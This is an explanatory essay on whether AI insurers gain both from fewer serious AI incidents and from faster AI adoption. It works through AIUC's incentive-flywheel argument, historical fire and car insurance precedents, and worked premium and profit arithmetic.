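# Do insurers' interests in preventing serious AI incidents and in fast AI adoption align?

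## The claim that insurers want both safety and adoption

AI insurance is a young branch of commercial insurance. A business that builds or uses an AI system pays an insurer a fee, and the insurer pays out if the system causes certain kinds of loss, such as when a chatbot invents a refund policy or an AI sales assistant leaks customers' personal data. Most older business policies do not mention AI, so neither side can be sure whether they cover it. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) names several start-ups that now offer AI insurance, including Armilla AI, Testudo, Vouch and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which employs Trout.

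Sellers of AI insurance tend to argue that insurers will push AI towards safety without slowing its adoption. Insurers want businesses to adopt AI quickly because each adopter is a possible customer, and they want serious incidents to be rare because they pay for them. Whether the argument holds depends on how insurers make money and which harms cost them money.

### The incentive flywheel

AIUC has argued most forcefully that insurers want both safety and adoption. It launched publicly in July 2025 with $15 million from investors. Goldman's *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?* (2025) identifies its founders as Rune Kvist, an early employee of the AI developer Anthropic; Brandon Wang, who had founded a consumer underwriting business; and Rajiv Dattani, a former McKinsey partner who had helped run METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. The three published an essay, *Underwriting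 Superintelligence*, the same month. The essay describes a "tightrope", quoted in The Star's *What if AI goes rogue?* (2025), between the damage that powerful AI could do and the risk that the West slows down alone and China dominates the century.

Kvist and Dattani present insurance as a way to get both safety and adoption, through a mechanism they call an incentive flywheel. They explained it in *Underwriting Superintelligence*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution that shares its title with their essay. An insurer that covers AI failures has to tell safe systems from dangerous ones to set a price, so it writes or pays for a standard, a list of safeguards and tests that a careful company should have in place. Any company can say that it meets the standard, so an auditor checks. The insurer then bases the price, and the decision to offer cover at all, on what the auditor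 found. The company that built the system fixes its weaknesses to get better terms, and shows the results to banks and hospitals that had been too nervous to buy, which then do. As more AI comes into use, more firms want insurance, and the insurer gets more income and more claims data.

Dattani argued that two pressures should keep insurers' pricing accurate: heavy requirements unrelated to real risk drive buyers away, and lax ones leave the insurer paying for accidents. In *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, Trout, Dattani and Kvist state the conclusion about safety and adoption: "Insurers' incentives are aligned with both goals."

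AIUC does not carry the losses itself. Dattani told The Cognitive Revolution that it would become a managing general agent, a firm that designs and sells policies for insurers who put up the money, and that its pay would rise and fall with those insurers' profits. That gives it a reason to judge risk accurately. But it also charges developers to certify their systems, and that income does not depend on claims in the same way. Kvist put the price at roughly five or six figures a year. TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026) reports that by February 2026 AIUC had launched a policy for ElevenLabs's AI agent, backed by traditional insurers, that covers data leaks and financial losses from the agent's false statements.

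Most of the people making this argument have a financial stake in it. Kvist, who sells the insurance, predicts a $500 billion market by 2030. The podcast's host invested in AIUC. Dawson and Wahl make a similar case in *The Next Guardrail for AI Is the Insurance Market*, on the website of Armilla, a rival seller. These interests don't make the argument wrong, and anyone can check its reasoning about incentives without trusting the people who make it. The history needs separate checking, because the founders rely on it heavily.

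### Philadelphia, 1752

Their favourite precedent is the Philadelphia Contributionship, a fire insurer Benjamin Franklin helped found in 1752. As Trout and colleagues tell it, Philadelphia was a fast-growing city of packed wooden houses whose owners did not bear the full cost of fires that spread. The insurer encouraged building in brick, taught fire prevention and paid for better equipment. They write that Franklin solved the fire crisis through market incentives, not regulation.

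Much of this account of insurance encouraging safety is accurate. The Philadelphia Contributionship's *Surveying the Present*, from the company's own archive, describes how two master builders, Joseph Fox and Samuel Rhoads, inspected houses before the directors decided whether to insure them and at what rate. Brick houses with nine-inch party walls and a railed door onto the roof got the best terms. Owners of wooden houses paid the most, and from 1769 the company refused to insure such houses. Encyclopedia of Greater Philadelphia's *Philadelphia Contributionship* says this refusal pushed the city's builders towards brick, and notes that the company gave money for chimney sweeping and fire equipment.

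The insurer had a lot of help, though. Franklin's volunteer fire brigade dates from 1736, sixteen years before the insurer was founded, and the practice of surveying houses came from London. In one case the company was enforcing a public rule. A local history, *The Philadelphia Contributionship*, records that it turned down a Mrs Lydia Biddle because of an unlawful wooden bakehouse next to her home. In 1795, according to The Philadelphia Contributionship's *Timeline*, it joined other insurers in petitioning the city to ban wooden buildings in crowded districts. It had refused to insure such buildings for twenty-six years, but apparently they were still a problem. "Solved" is also too strong, since a fire in 1850 destroyed 354 buildings.

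Charleston had a fire insurance mutual (an insurer owned by its policyholders) by about 1735, so the founders are wrong to call the Philadelphia company America's first. The Charleston mutual collapsed after a single fire in 1740 caused more losses than it could pay. The Philadelphia company survived, but it could not impose whatever rules it liked. In 1784 its policyholders voted against insuring houses with trees in front, because hoses could not get past them, and owners who liked their trees set up a rival insurer that year. The older company dropped its ban in 1810.

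The most important feature of the Philadelphia case for AI is that neighbours had the same insurer. Trout points out that a fire-resistant house also protects the houses around it, a benefit the owner ignores. An insurer covering the whole street gains much of that benefit because it pays fewer claims. This is a real economic argument, and probably the best one the founders have, but it depends on the neighbours sharing an insurer. A stranger harmed by somebody else's AI system may not have a policy with any insurer.

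### Three claims that travel together

The case for AI insurance runs together three statements that need separate evidence:

1. Insurers gain when more businesses adopt AI.
2. Insurers gain when AI causes fewer incidents.
3. These two gains together make AI safe enough.

The flywheel argument is almost entirely about the gains, which do not establish that AI will be "safe enough." Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 firms that use the same AI agent and earns $1,000 on each policy after costs. Another 1,000 adopters would bring in another $1 million, so the insurer welcomes adoption. It also welcomes fewer accidents, because this year's claims come out of premiums it has already collected. A safeguard costing $2 million a year would prevent $1 million of claims and $9 million of harm to people who cannot claim against any of the firms. If the insurer pays for the safeguard, it loses $1 million.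 If it makes its customers pay, each spends $2,000 to prevent $1,000 of claims, and they look for another insurer. So nobody installs the safeguard, and society forgoes a net benefit of $8 million a year.

It is hard to tell how far AIUC's own people believe the strongest version of the claim. The joint op-ed comes close to it with the argument that insurance did this for Philadelphia and "can do the same for AI". Kvist was more careful on the podcast, where he granted that the market may be unable to cover the largest risks and that government may have to take the top layer, as it does for American nuclear power. Trout, writing alone, calls good outcomes possible but "not a given", and wants changes in the law to achieve them.

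### Inside one policy

Kvist gave The Star the example of a retailer whose chatbot misinforms shoppers about returns. A small online furniture shop could be such a retailer. It would be a deployer because it bought its AI agent and uses it to answer customers, while the company that built the underlying model would be the developer. The figures that follow are invented, though Dattani puts smaller companies' AI losses in the thousands or tens of thousands of dollars.

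The insurer reckons there is a 5% chance in a year that the agent promises refunds the shop then has to honour, costing $40,000, and a 1% chance that it leaks customer data, costing $500,000. Multiplying each loss by its probability and adding the results gives the expected loss:

0.05 × $40,000 + 0.01 × $500,000 = $2,000 + $5,000 = $7,000

In most years the insurer will pay this shop nothing, but occasionally it will pay a lot. Over thousands of shops, the average payout per shop should be near $7,000 a year, provided their accidents are unrelated. The insurer adds $2,000 for expenses such as the broker's commission, inspections and claims staff, and $1,000 for profit. The shop therefore pays $10,000 for the year, which is called the premium.

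The insurer also sets a policy limit, the most it will pay under the policy, which here is $1 million. If a leak costs $3 million, the shop must find the other $2 million or go under, while the insurer loses no more than it would from a $1 million leak. AIUC says its policies cover losses of up to $50 million, according to Coverager's *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company raises $15 million*. An exclusion is a clause that removes a kind of loss from cover entirely. For example, the law firm Fenwick describes a standard exclusion for generative AI that an industry body introduced for general liability policies in January 2026.

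Insurers also buy insurance, from reinsurers that take a share of the premiums and pay a share of the losses. Dattani said that the risk often ends up with reinsurers. The firm that tests the chatbot can therefore be separated by two contracts from the firm that loses money when the chatbot fails.

Once the shop has insurance, it may stop paying someone to check the agent's larger refunds. This is moral hazard, the weaker incentive to take care when someone else bears the loss. Insurance can therefore increase risk at first, and the insurer's efforts have to offset that increase before they improve safety overall. A common remedy is to leave the policyholder with part of each loss. Readers of the technology forum Hacker News raised the problem in a discussion of the founders' essay, which frontpage reproduces, and a user called brdd, apparently one of the essay's authors, replied with this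 remedy.

Adverse selection is the tendency of the riskiest buyers to want insurance most, when the insurer cannot tell them from safer ones. Suppose half the shops are careful, with an expected loss of $4,000, and half are careless, with an expected loss of $10,000. The average is still $7,000, so an insurer that sees no difference charges everyone $10,000. The careful shops realize they are overpaying and leave. Each careless shop that stays costs the insurer $10,000 in claims, on average, and $2,000 in expenses, so the insurer loses an average of $2,000 per policy.

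Audits like AIUC's are partly a defence against this. With a reliable audit, the insurer could charge careful shops $7,000 and careless shops $13,000. A careless shop could then save $6,000 a year by becoming careful, and would do so if the change cost less than that. The founders are counting on this price difference. It depends on an audit that measures the right thing, and it disappears if the insurer charges by company size alone.

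### Why liability insurance tracks lawsuits

Insurance Journal's *AIUC Emerges From Stealth With $15M Seed* (2025) describes AIUC's product as liability cover for AI vendors and their customers. Unlike fire insurance, which pays the owner of the house, liability insurance compensates third parties when the policyholder is legally responsible for harming them. The insurer's interest in preventing harm therefore depends on what courts award, or on what the parties settle for based on what they expect a court to decide.

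Suppose the furniture shop's agent wrongly tells 10,000 customers that they have missed the deadline for a $30 refund. The harm totals $300,000. Most customers don't pursue the refund, but 200 complain, threaten to sue and get their money, which costs $6,000. Even if the policy covers all of that cost, preventing the $300,000 harm would save the insurer only $6,000.

There are other reasons a company may not pay for harm it causes. A job applicant rejected by an algorithm may never learn that software made the decision. Another person may know what happened but be unable to prove negligence. A company may also be judgment-proof, meaning it has too few assets to pay for the harm it might cause. Trout lists this as one reason the law does not make AI developers careful enough, because a large enough catastrophe would bankrupt the developer and leave victims or taxpayers to absorb the remaining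 losses. Such a company also has little reason of its own to buy a very large policy, since most of the payout would protect other people.

One Hacker News commenter made the same objection in general terms, writing that the scheme only works if the insured companies face consequences when things go wrong. The user brdd agreed, and replied that insurers can insist on good practice and help clarify who is liable. They can, but they insist in order to reduce the claims they expect to pay, so they lack that reason where nobody can bring a claim. Trout accepts much of this. The remedy in Trout's essay is for legislators to assign liability more clearly and force companies to disclose more, so that harm leads to claims more often.

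## When preventing accidents raises an insurer's profit

Even where a harm does lead to a claim, an insurer doesn't always profit from preventing it. Its profit from a year's policies is:

profit = number of policies × (premium − expected loss − expenses)

The equation leaves out what insurers earn by investing premiums until claims are due. A safeguard that cuts the expected loss by more than it adds to expenses will raise profit if the premium and the number of policies don't change. Both stay mostly the same within a single policy year, but they can change over several years.

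### Before and after renewal

Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 lenders that use AI agents to process loan applications. Each lender has a 1% chance per year of an accident costing $10 million, so the expected annual loss is $100,000 per lender. The insurer charges each lender a premium of $150,000 a year and has expenses of $30,000 per lender. Its expected annual profit is therefore $20,000 per lender, or $20 million in total.

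Just after collecting the year's premiums, the insurer starts sending an engineer to test each client's agent. The test costs $10,000 per client each year and halves the chance of an accident, which lowers the expected loss by $50,000. Because the clients have already paid, the insurer keeps the whole saving, and its profit per client triples to $60,000.

At renewal, brokers can show other insurers the test results and ask for a lower price. How far the premium falls depends on how much profit the insurer can keep. If profit stays at 13.3% of the premium, the insurer's $90,000 in costs make up the other 86.7%, so the premium is about $103,800 and the profit about $13,800.

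| Per client | Before the check | Same year, after the check | After renewal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premium | $150,000 | $150,000 | $103,800 |
| Expected loss | $100,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Expenses | $30,000 | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| Profit | $20,000 | $60,000 | $13,800 |

The insurer now earns less per client than it did before it made its clients safer. To earn $20 million again, it needs about 1,444 clients, a rise of 44%.

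The constant share is an assumption, though a reasonable one. Part of an insurer's profit compensates investors for the money they set aside against bad years, and insuring safer clients requires less of that money. Investors who can invest the rest elsewhere may not mind the smaller profit. If the insurer could instead keep $20,000 on every client, the premium would fall only to $110,000, and any new client would increase the insurer's total profit.

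With a constant share, the general condition is simple. Profit is a fixed fraction of total premium income, so it rises only if premium income rises. Premium income rises after a price cut only if demand responds more than proportionally, meaning that a 1% fall in price brings in more than 1% extra buyers. Economists call the size of this response the price elasticity of demand, written here as *e*. Some clients may also come because AI has become safer, whatever the insurance costs. If they raise the client count by a further proportion *a*, then:

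new profit ÷ old profit = (old premium ÷ new premium)^(*e* − 1) × (1 + *a*)

When *a* is zero, prevention raises the insurer's long-run profit only if *e* is above 1. If *e* is 0.5, the lower premium brings in about 200 new clients, but total profit still falls by 17%, to $16.6 million. Profit returns to its original level only if safety itself adds another 20% to the client count.

New clients could come from rival insurers, from companies already using AI without cover, or from companies that start using AI. Only the last group adds to adoption, and a lower premium probably won't persuade many companies to start. If a lender spends $2 million a year on its agent and the staff who run it, saving $46,000 on insurance lowers its total cost by about 2%. So safety increases adoption mostly through *a*, the customers who were waiting for AI to become safer. They are the nervous banks and hospitals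 in Kvist and Dattani's flywheel, and it is hard to know in advance how many there are.

An insurer might run the check even if it attracted no new clients. It gains $40 million in the first year and then earns about $6.2 million a year less than it used to, so the gain takes six and a half years to disappear. Clients who expect the check may demand their discount in advance, which would shrink the gain. But an insurer that doesn't run the check may not keep earning its old $20 million either, because a rival that runs it can sell the same cover for $46,000 less.

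### Reasons to reduce risk

Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue, two American law professors, made the general case for insurers as safety regulators in *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012), against a large economic literature that treats insurance mainly as a source of moral hazard. In a condensed version for the Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, they give three reasons why insurers would want to reduce risk. Once a client has paid its premium, the insurer keeps the money it would have paid out for any covered loss the client avoids. Insurers also compete on price, so one that finds a cheap safeguard can require it, lower the premium by more than the safeguard costs, and win customers. Cheaper insurance also attracts people who could not afford it before.

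The fixed-premium reason applies to any insurer with a policy in force. Price competition can also be a strong motive, because clients switch between insurers easily and a single firm's *e* may be far above 1, at least until rivals copy the safeguard. The larger-market reason is the weakest of the three for AI, because it requires total demand for cover to grow quickly as premiums fall.

Ben-Shahar and Logue also show how insurers can pay for safety that individual customers would neglect. Their example is LoJack, a hidden transmitter that helps police recover stolen cars. It deters theft generally, so much of the benefit goes to other owners, and people buy too few. An insurer that covers many of those other owners gains when thefts fall among all of them, and insurers often give a 20% discount to drivers who install LoJack. Franklin's fire company had the same advantage when it insured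 neighbouring houses.

They are less optimistic about insurers that pay only for their own customers' injuries. Such an insurer has little reason to discourage heavy vehicles, which protect their drivers but do more damage to everyone else. A liability insurer has to pay for that damage, so it charges customers for the risk. Ben-Shahar and Logue concede in the original article that "the profit motive is not a panacea" and that insurers' incentives will sometimes diverge from society's.

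Some writers on AI repeat the optimistic part of this argument but leave out the pricing problem. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, an opinion piece on the OECD's AI policy website, recommends that insurers make good AI governance a condition of full cover. It calls this a "win-win", with fewer claims for the insurer and lower premiums for careful clients. Both could happen, but lower premiums also reduce the insurer's income, and the piece does not discuss whether new business would make up the difference.

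### A disaster that shrinks the market

An AI insurer would want fewer serious incidents even if it paid no claims for them, because one disaster could frighten customers and governments so badly that far fewer companies use AI. The insurer would then sell fewer policies.

Serious AI accidents are usually compared with nuclear ones. Trout (2025) writes in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that public and regulatory backlash hurt the nuclear industry's profits and slowed its expansion in the United States after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, and in Japan after the 2011 accident at Fukushima. Japan shut down nearly all its reactors for several years. The two accidents, along with Chernobyl, also strengthened successful anti-nuclear movements in Germany and Switzerland. Trout thinks a comparable AI accident could cause a new "AI winter", in which the industry contracts and the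 public loses the benefits of AI for a generation.

The risk of losing customers gives insurers a motive to prevent even harms that no policy covers. If an AI agent disabled a power grid and every insurer had excluded the loss, insurers would pay no claims for it but could still lose customers.

But the motive is weaker for a single insurer than for the industry. Suppose the insurer with 1,000 clients has a tenth of the market, and a disaster would halve the market for ten years. The insurer would lose $10 million a year, or $100 million in total. A measure that reduced the chance of the disaster by one percentage point would be worth $1 million to that insurer and $10 million to all insurers together. If the measure cost $3 million, no insurer of that size would pay for it alone. Trout describes the same problem among AI developers, where a careless developer keeps the savings from cutting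 corners but its competitors share the damage to the industry's reputation.

Companies can also protect their reputations by hiding bad news. After the Three Mile Island accident, the plant's owner sued the reactor's manufacturer, and the case began to expose damaging information about both companies. Other nuclear plant owners pressed them to settle, and they did. The American industry built an unusually effective system of self-regulation, but only after companies had learned from the accident how much each could lose from another's mistakes.

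American Nuclear Insurers already provided the operators' liability insurance before the accident, and Trout accepts that sceptics have a point when they raise this. There might have been more accidents without that insurer, but it is hard to tell. Still, the insurer's interest in a healthy nuclear industry did not prevent the accident that damaged the industry most.

### Crash tests and airbags

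Car insurers have spent decades trying to make other companies' products safer. American and Canadian car insurers provide all the funding for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), its president told Congress (Harkey, 2025). The institute crash-tests new vehicles, publishes ratings and gives awards to manufacturers that do well.

Some of this work has clearly changed products. One of the institute's awards goes to makers of lorry trailers with strong rear guards, which stop a car from sliding underneath in a collision. In 2015, 1% of trailers sold in the United States met the standard, and by 2025 more than two-thirds did. The federal government updated its rule in 2022, but the insurers' standard is still much stricter.

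Insurers' claims records have also helped make cars safer. According to IIHS's *Who we are*, an affiliated data institute found that cars with electronic stability control, which helps prevent skids, had 15% to 17% lower collision losses. Together with the institute's other research, these figures encouraged more manufacturers to fit the system. The government later required it on all new passenger vehicles, and Harkey credits that rule with saving nearly 30,000 lives.

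Airbags took much longer. *Safety Sells* (Albaum 2005) dates the first patent application for a car airbag to 1952. Congress created federal car safety standards in 1966, and regulators soon began considering whether to require restraints that work automatically. Ford and General Motors helped develop airbags at first, then opposed such a requirement until driver airbags proved popular with buyers in the early 1990s. The insurers' institute was a leading supporter of the requirement. When the Reagan administration withdrew an automatic-restraint rule in 1981, the insurer State Farm sued, and two years later the Supreme Court ruled against the withdrawal. According to Harkey, the airbag requirement saved 70,000 lives through 2019. Albaum discloses having served on the institute's board for eighteen years, and the institute supported the book.

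The renewal arithmetic doesn't explain why insurers pushed for devices that would reduce claims and, eventually, premiums. By 1997, 45 states had made car insurance compulsory, so cheaper premiums could not have brought in many new drivers. Part of the reason may be that in most states a regulator has to approve an insurer's pricing rules, which can leave the insurer paying for rising injury costs before it can charge for them. Public image also played a part. An article on Common Dreams, a progressive news site, says that after several large insurers lost a bruising 1988 referendum in California, they agreed to fund a road safety lobby because some executives wanted to look better to their customers.

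So insurers sometimes do more for safety than a simple profit calculation predicts. But auto insurers could not force carmakers to act, because their customers were drivers. They had to persuade car buyers through ratings or persuade the government to make rules. Harkey's institute petitioned regulators in 2013 to require antilock brakes on motorcycles, and again ten years later after finding that fatal crash rates were 22% lower for motorcycles with them. By June 2025 it had received no answer to either petition. An insurer that covers only the deployers of an AI model has a similar problem with the model's developer.

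### What insurance does to drivers

Crash tests improve the car, but an insurer can also try to change how its customers drive. Jin and Vasserman (2019), in *Buying Data from Consumers*, studied a large American insurer that offered new customers a device that plugged into their cars and recorded mileage, speed, night driving and hard braking for up to six months. Drivers got a small discount for joining and, if they drove well, a further discount at renewal. The data covered more than a million drivers in 22 states between 2012 and 2016.

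Jin and Vasserman compared the same drivers' claims during and after monitoring, because safe drivers are more likely to volunteer and comparing volunteers with everyone else would exaggerate the device's effect. They used changes among unmonitored drivers to remove any general trend. Drivers made 23% fewer liability claims in the period when the device was in the car, or about one fewer claim for every 110 drivers. The device was recording for only 142 days of that period on average, and adjusting for this gives a reduction of about 30% for a fully monitored six months.

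The programme raised the insurer's profits, partly because the insurer did not have to pass on the whole benefit to drivers. Drivers who finished monitoring made 22% fewer claims in the next period than unmonitored drivers, but their average renewal discount was 7%. NBER's *Voluntary Self-Monitoring in the Auto Insurance Market* (2021) explains that only this insurer could see the scores, so it could undercut its rivals and still charge good drivers a higher markup. The premium therefore need not fall as far as in the lender example, as long as competitors cannot see which customers are safe.

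There are two reasons to be cautious about the 30%. Claims went back up after monitoring ended, so the device did not permanently improve people's driving. Only about 10% to 20% of new customers completed the programme, and Jin and Vasserman warn that volunteers may respond more than other people would. They estimate that the average driver would give up $93 to avoid being monitored, and that the programme's gain for the whole market was about $13 per driver a year.

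The study also starts with people who already have insurance. It shows that an insurer can make its own customers safer, but not that insurance makes people safer than they would be without it. Trout calls the latter a net regulatory effect, meaning that harm falls even after accounting for moral hazard.

Cohen and Dehejia (2003), in *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities*, tested for moral hazard directly, using data from all fifty states and Washington, DC, from 1970 to 1998. Because states with many uninsured drivers may have dangerous roads for unrelated reasons, they looked at changes in the number of uninsured drivers that came from new compulsory insurance laws. The laws reduced the uninsured share by about 2.4 percentage points, from a base of 12.9%. They estimate that road deaths rose by 2% for each percentage point drop in that share.

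That is a surprisingly large effect. If 1% of drivers buy insurance and total deaths rise by 2%, those drivers must be causing extra deaths equal to twice an average driver's share. Cohen and Dehejia suggest that uninsured drivers may already be unusually dangerous, but that still seems a large effect to attribute to liability insurance. The result also loses statistical significance when they look only at the few years around each law. Their estimates of the laws' overall effect on deaths show increases or decreases depending on what else they control for. They think that people who stayed uninsured may have driven more carefully because they were now breaking the law, which would hide some of the harm from insurance.

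Similarly, *On the Road Again* (2018) found, using data from 1982 to 2006, that states had higher traffic death rates when they raised the minimum cover drivers must buy. The moral hazard effect is probably real, even if the estimate of 2% per percentage point is too high.

Cohen and Dehejia also examined no-fault laws, under which drivers claim from their own insurers and have less right to sue each other. They estimate that these laws increased traffic deaths by about 6%, which would be 2,400 to 3,200 more deaths a year if the whole country adopted them. Earlier studies had disagreed about this effect, partly because states tended to introduce no-fault rules and compulsory insurance together. The result fits Ben-Shahar and Logue's point about heavy vehicles, because an insurer that does not pay for injuries to other people has less reason to charge for the risk of causing them.

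The car studies suggest that insurance alone can make drivers less careful, and that watching them closely and rewarding good behaviour can make them more careful. They don't show which effect is larger for a typical policy. For an AI insurer, the answer would depend a great deal on whether the testing continues after the client buys the policy.

### Data centres and debt

Besides selling cover for AI mistakes, insurers make money from AI by insuring the data centres that house it, and they currently have a large financial stake in that business. Willard (2026), in *Global data centre insurance market projected to exceed $24bn by 2030*, reports a forecast from Allianz Commercial that data-centre insurance will grow from about $11 billion to more than $24 billion by 2030. In *Viewpoint*, Delpuech (2026), an analyst at S&P Global Ratings, calls the largest data-centre campuses the insurance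 industry's latest growth opportunity.

These forecasts make Kvist's prediction of a $500 billion AI insurance market by 2030 look very ambitious. If he means yearly premiums, the market would be more than twenty times the size Allianz expects for data centres. It would also be nearly twice the size of the American car insurance market in 2017, which Jin and Vasserman put at $267 billion in premiums.

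Demand for data-centre cover already exceeds what insurers can easily supply. The broker Aon expanded its data-centre programme to $5 billion in July 2026 (Rosanes, 2026, *Aon expands data center insurance program to $5bn amid capacity crunch*). Even so, up to half the value of a very large campus may be uninsured (Rosanes, 2026, *Data center values outstrip insurance capacity as AI build-out accelerates*). The insurer Zurich expects the industry may soon have to sell some of the risk to investors (Illien, Doenecke and Naik, 2026, *Zurich Sees Data Center Boom Spurring Insurance Securitization*).

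Some of the growth will bypass commercial insurers. *AI Data Centers Are on Track to Fuel 'Explosive' Growth* (Naik, 2026) describes a boom in captives, insurance companies owned by the firms they insure. Premiums paid to a captive stay within the same corporate group.

An insurer that sells property cover for data centres has good reasons to care about fires, floods and power failures, but almost no direct reason to care whether the models inside leak data or give dangerous advice. If a chatbot misleads a million people without damaging the building, the property insurer pays nothing. This insurer gains from AI adoption, because adoption leads to more data centres, but it has a much weaker interest in AI safety than a company that sells liability cover.

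Insurers also lend to the AI industry. Lucas (2026) reports in *Insurers are funding AI infrastructure* that they have put enough money into this infrastructure that the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, the American state regulators' organisation, is examining the credit risk of data centres. Many of these insurers sell life insurance and would never handle a claim about a faulty AI agent. They want borrowers to repay, so they would be hurt both by a disaster that shrank the AI industry and by safety rules that delayed a borrower's revenue.

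Dayen (2026) argues in *The AI Bailout Could Be Baked Into the AI Bubble* that some owners of life insurers may not bear the full cost of bad AI loans. Private credit firms own many AI-related assets, and a number of these firms belong to private equity groups that also own life insurers. If such an insurer fails, state guaranty funds pay its policyholders. Dayen is writing critically in a left-leaning magazine, but if he is right, part of the insurance industry could profit from rapid AI growth while others cover its losses in a crash.

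## When risk raises an insurer's profit

In the renewal example, safer lenders paid smaller premiums, and the insurer earned less from each of them. If the insurance industry eliminated AI agent failures entirely, nobody would buy insurance against them, and the industry would earn nothing from it.

In *The Dark Side of Insurance*, Avraham and Porat (2023) build a general theory on this dependence. A single insurer gains from fewer claims this year, but insurers as a group need enough accidents in future years to keep people buying cover. Avraham and Porat argue that if insurers could jointly set the level of risk in society, they would set it "a few notches above the socially optimal level". The optimal level isn't zero, since some precautions cost more than the accidents they prevent.

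The law professors Avraham and Porat concede several limits to their argument. Insurers don't want risk to rise forever, because at some point customers would stop buying cover or give up the insured activity, such as driving. Avraham and Porat also expect insurers to make a real effort to prevent any event that could bring large claims from many policyholders at once and bankrupt the insurer. They decline to judge whether insurers raise risks intentionally, and try to show only that insurers have a motive to raise risks and follow practices that would serve it.

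No insurer can directly set the level of risk, but American insurers can act together more easily than most companies because the McCarran-Ferguson Act exempts much of their business from federal antitrust law. Health insurers lost the exemption in 2021. American insurers are also close to their regulators. Avraham and Porat cite a study of 271 state insurance commissioners between 2000 and 2018, which found that 38% went on to work in the industry.

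### What a cautious buyer will pay

A buyer who dislikes risk will pay more than the expected loss to get rid of it. If an accident with probability *p* would cost the buyer *L*, the expected loss is *pL*, and the most the buyer will pay on top of that is roughly:

½ × *A* × *p*(1 − *p*) × *L*²

Here *p*(1 − *p*)*L*² is the variance of the loss, a measure of how unpredictable it is, and *A* measures how much the buyer dislikes unpredictability. The variance is zero when the accident is impossible or certain, and greatest when *p* is one half.

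Take a shop owner worth $1 million whose AI agent might cause a $100,000 loss. A plausible *A* for a person with that much money is 0.000002, which gives these figures:

| Chance of the accident | Expected loss | Most the owner will pay on top |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $1,000 | $99 |
| 2% | $2,000 | $196 |
| 10% | $10,000 | $900 |
| 50% | $50,000 | $2,500 |
| 90% | $90,000 | $900 |

The insurer has to pay its expenses out of the amount in the right-hand column. If they are $150 per policy, the insurer can't profitably cover a 1% risk, because the policy costs it $1,150 and the owner will pay at most $1,099. At a 2% risk, the policy costs $2,150 and the owner will pay up to $2,196. Doubling the accident rate therefore gains the insurer a customer and up to $46 of profit.

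The insurer can also lose the customer if the risk gets too high. If the agent is worth $5,000 a year to the shop, the owner will switch it off once the chance of an accident passes about 4.6%, because at that point the expected loss and the extra payment add up to $5,000. So this insurer would prefer an accident rate just under 4.6%, which is far below one half but still too high for the shop.

Economists have modelled this choice since the 1980s. In *Insurance Markets with Loss-Prevention Activity*, Schlesinger and Venezian (1986) asked what pattern of losses would be most profitable for an insurer that can charge whatever customers will pay. The answer depends heavily on whether the insurer can bundle prevention with its policies, so that only policyholders benefit.

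Suppose the insurer monitors its clients' agents and cuts their risk from 2% to 1%. An owner who turns down the policy still faces a 2% risk, so owners will still pay $2,196 for the policy. Expected claims fall by $1,000, which the insurer keeps, minus the cost of monitoring. If the insurer instead persuades the model's developer to fix the fault for everybody, the uninsured risk also falls to 1%, and owners will pay only $1,099. An insurer with no competitors therefore has a good reason to sell monitoring and a much weaker one to campaign for a safer model.

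Schlesinger and Venezian showed that customers can sometimes be better off with a monopoly insurer than with competing ones. But a later paper, *Loss Modification Incentives for Insurers under Expected Utility and Loss Aversion*, finds that under many common assumptions about how people feel about risk, the insurer's most profitable accident probability is much closer to one half than to zero. Most insured accidents are far rarer than that, so the insurer would gain from making them more common, as long as people carried on with the activity. The simple formula works less well for ruinous losses, where the most profitable probability is lower. For a loss of the shop owner's entire $1 million, the most profitable probability is about 34% if *A* stays constant.

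The size of the loss matters more than its probability, because *L* is squared in the formula. *(Non-)Insurance Markets, Loss Size Manipulation and Competition* (Hinloopen and Soetevent, 2020) uses theory and an experiment to study insurers that can influence what a service costs. Such insurers may gain from pushing the cost up, because people who could have paid the old bill themselves now want insurance. Competition between insurers removed the profit, but the market did not return to its original state, in which there was no insurance.

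All of this depends on *A*, which is tiny for a large company. Its shareholders usually own parts of many other companies, so one firm's bad year matters little to them. Suppose a company worth $10 billion is as cautious as the shop owner in proportion to its wealth, so that its *A* is 10,000 times smaller. To insure against a 1% chance of losing $10 million, it would pay only $99 more than the expected loss of $100,000, and that $99 wouldn't cover an insurer's expenses.

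Trout treats firms as typically risk-neutral, meaning they won't pay more than the expected loss just to avoid uncertainty. Large firms still buy insurance, and Trout says many do so for the insurer's skill in preventing losses and handling claims. An insurer that sells prevention to large firms can't let its clients have too many accidents. The profit from clients' risk aversion comes mainly from small deployers like the shop.

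### After a disaster

Insurance prices rise after a disaster. More people want insurance because they are frightened, and insurers that have just paid large claims have less money to support new policies. Those insurers also raise their estimates of the risk.

During the American liability insurance crisis of the mid-1980s, premiums across the industry rose by 78% in 1985 and another 68% in 1986, roughly tripling, according to Cummins and Weiss. Many customers could not buy cover at any price. Unpredictable claims, such as those for pollution, contributed more to the crisis than any single accident did, but a large AI disaster would also leave insurers unsure what future claims would cost.

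Whether an insurer gains overall from a disaster depends on how much of the damage it had to pay for. Suppose an insurer earns $1,000 a year on each of 1,000 policies, and then a disaster costs it $30 million. Afterwards it has 1,500 customers and earns $4,000 a year on each, so its yearly profit rises from $1 million to $6 million. At an extra $5 million a year, it needs six years to recover its loss, and new competitors will probably bring prices down before then. A rival of the same size whose policies excluded the disaster would be $5 million ahead after the first year.

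Legal Planet's *The Economics of Insurance in the Face of Climate Change* (2013) examines a similar problem in reply to a newspaper column predicting that insurers would fight climate change because it would cost them money. If insurers compete freely, they pass the cost of higher risk on to customers and have no reason to care whether risk rises. If a regulator caps their premiums and forbids them to leave the market, they bear the cost themselves and want less risk. A monopolist would welcome more risk if it could raise its prices now and go bankrupt when the disaster comes.

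AI insurers are closest to the first case because they can usually refuse to cover AI. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) cites a report that state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI damage.

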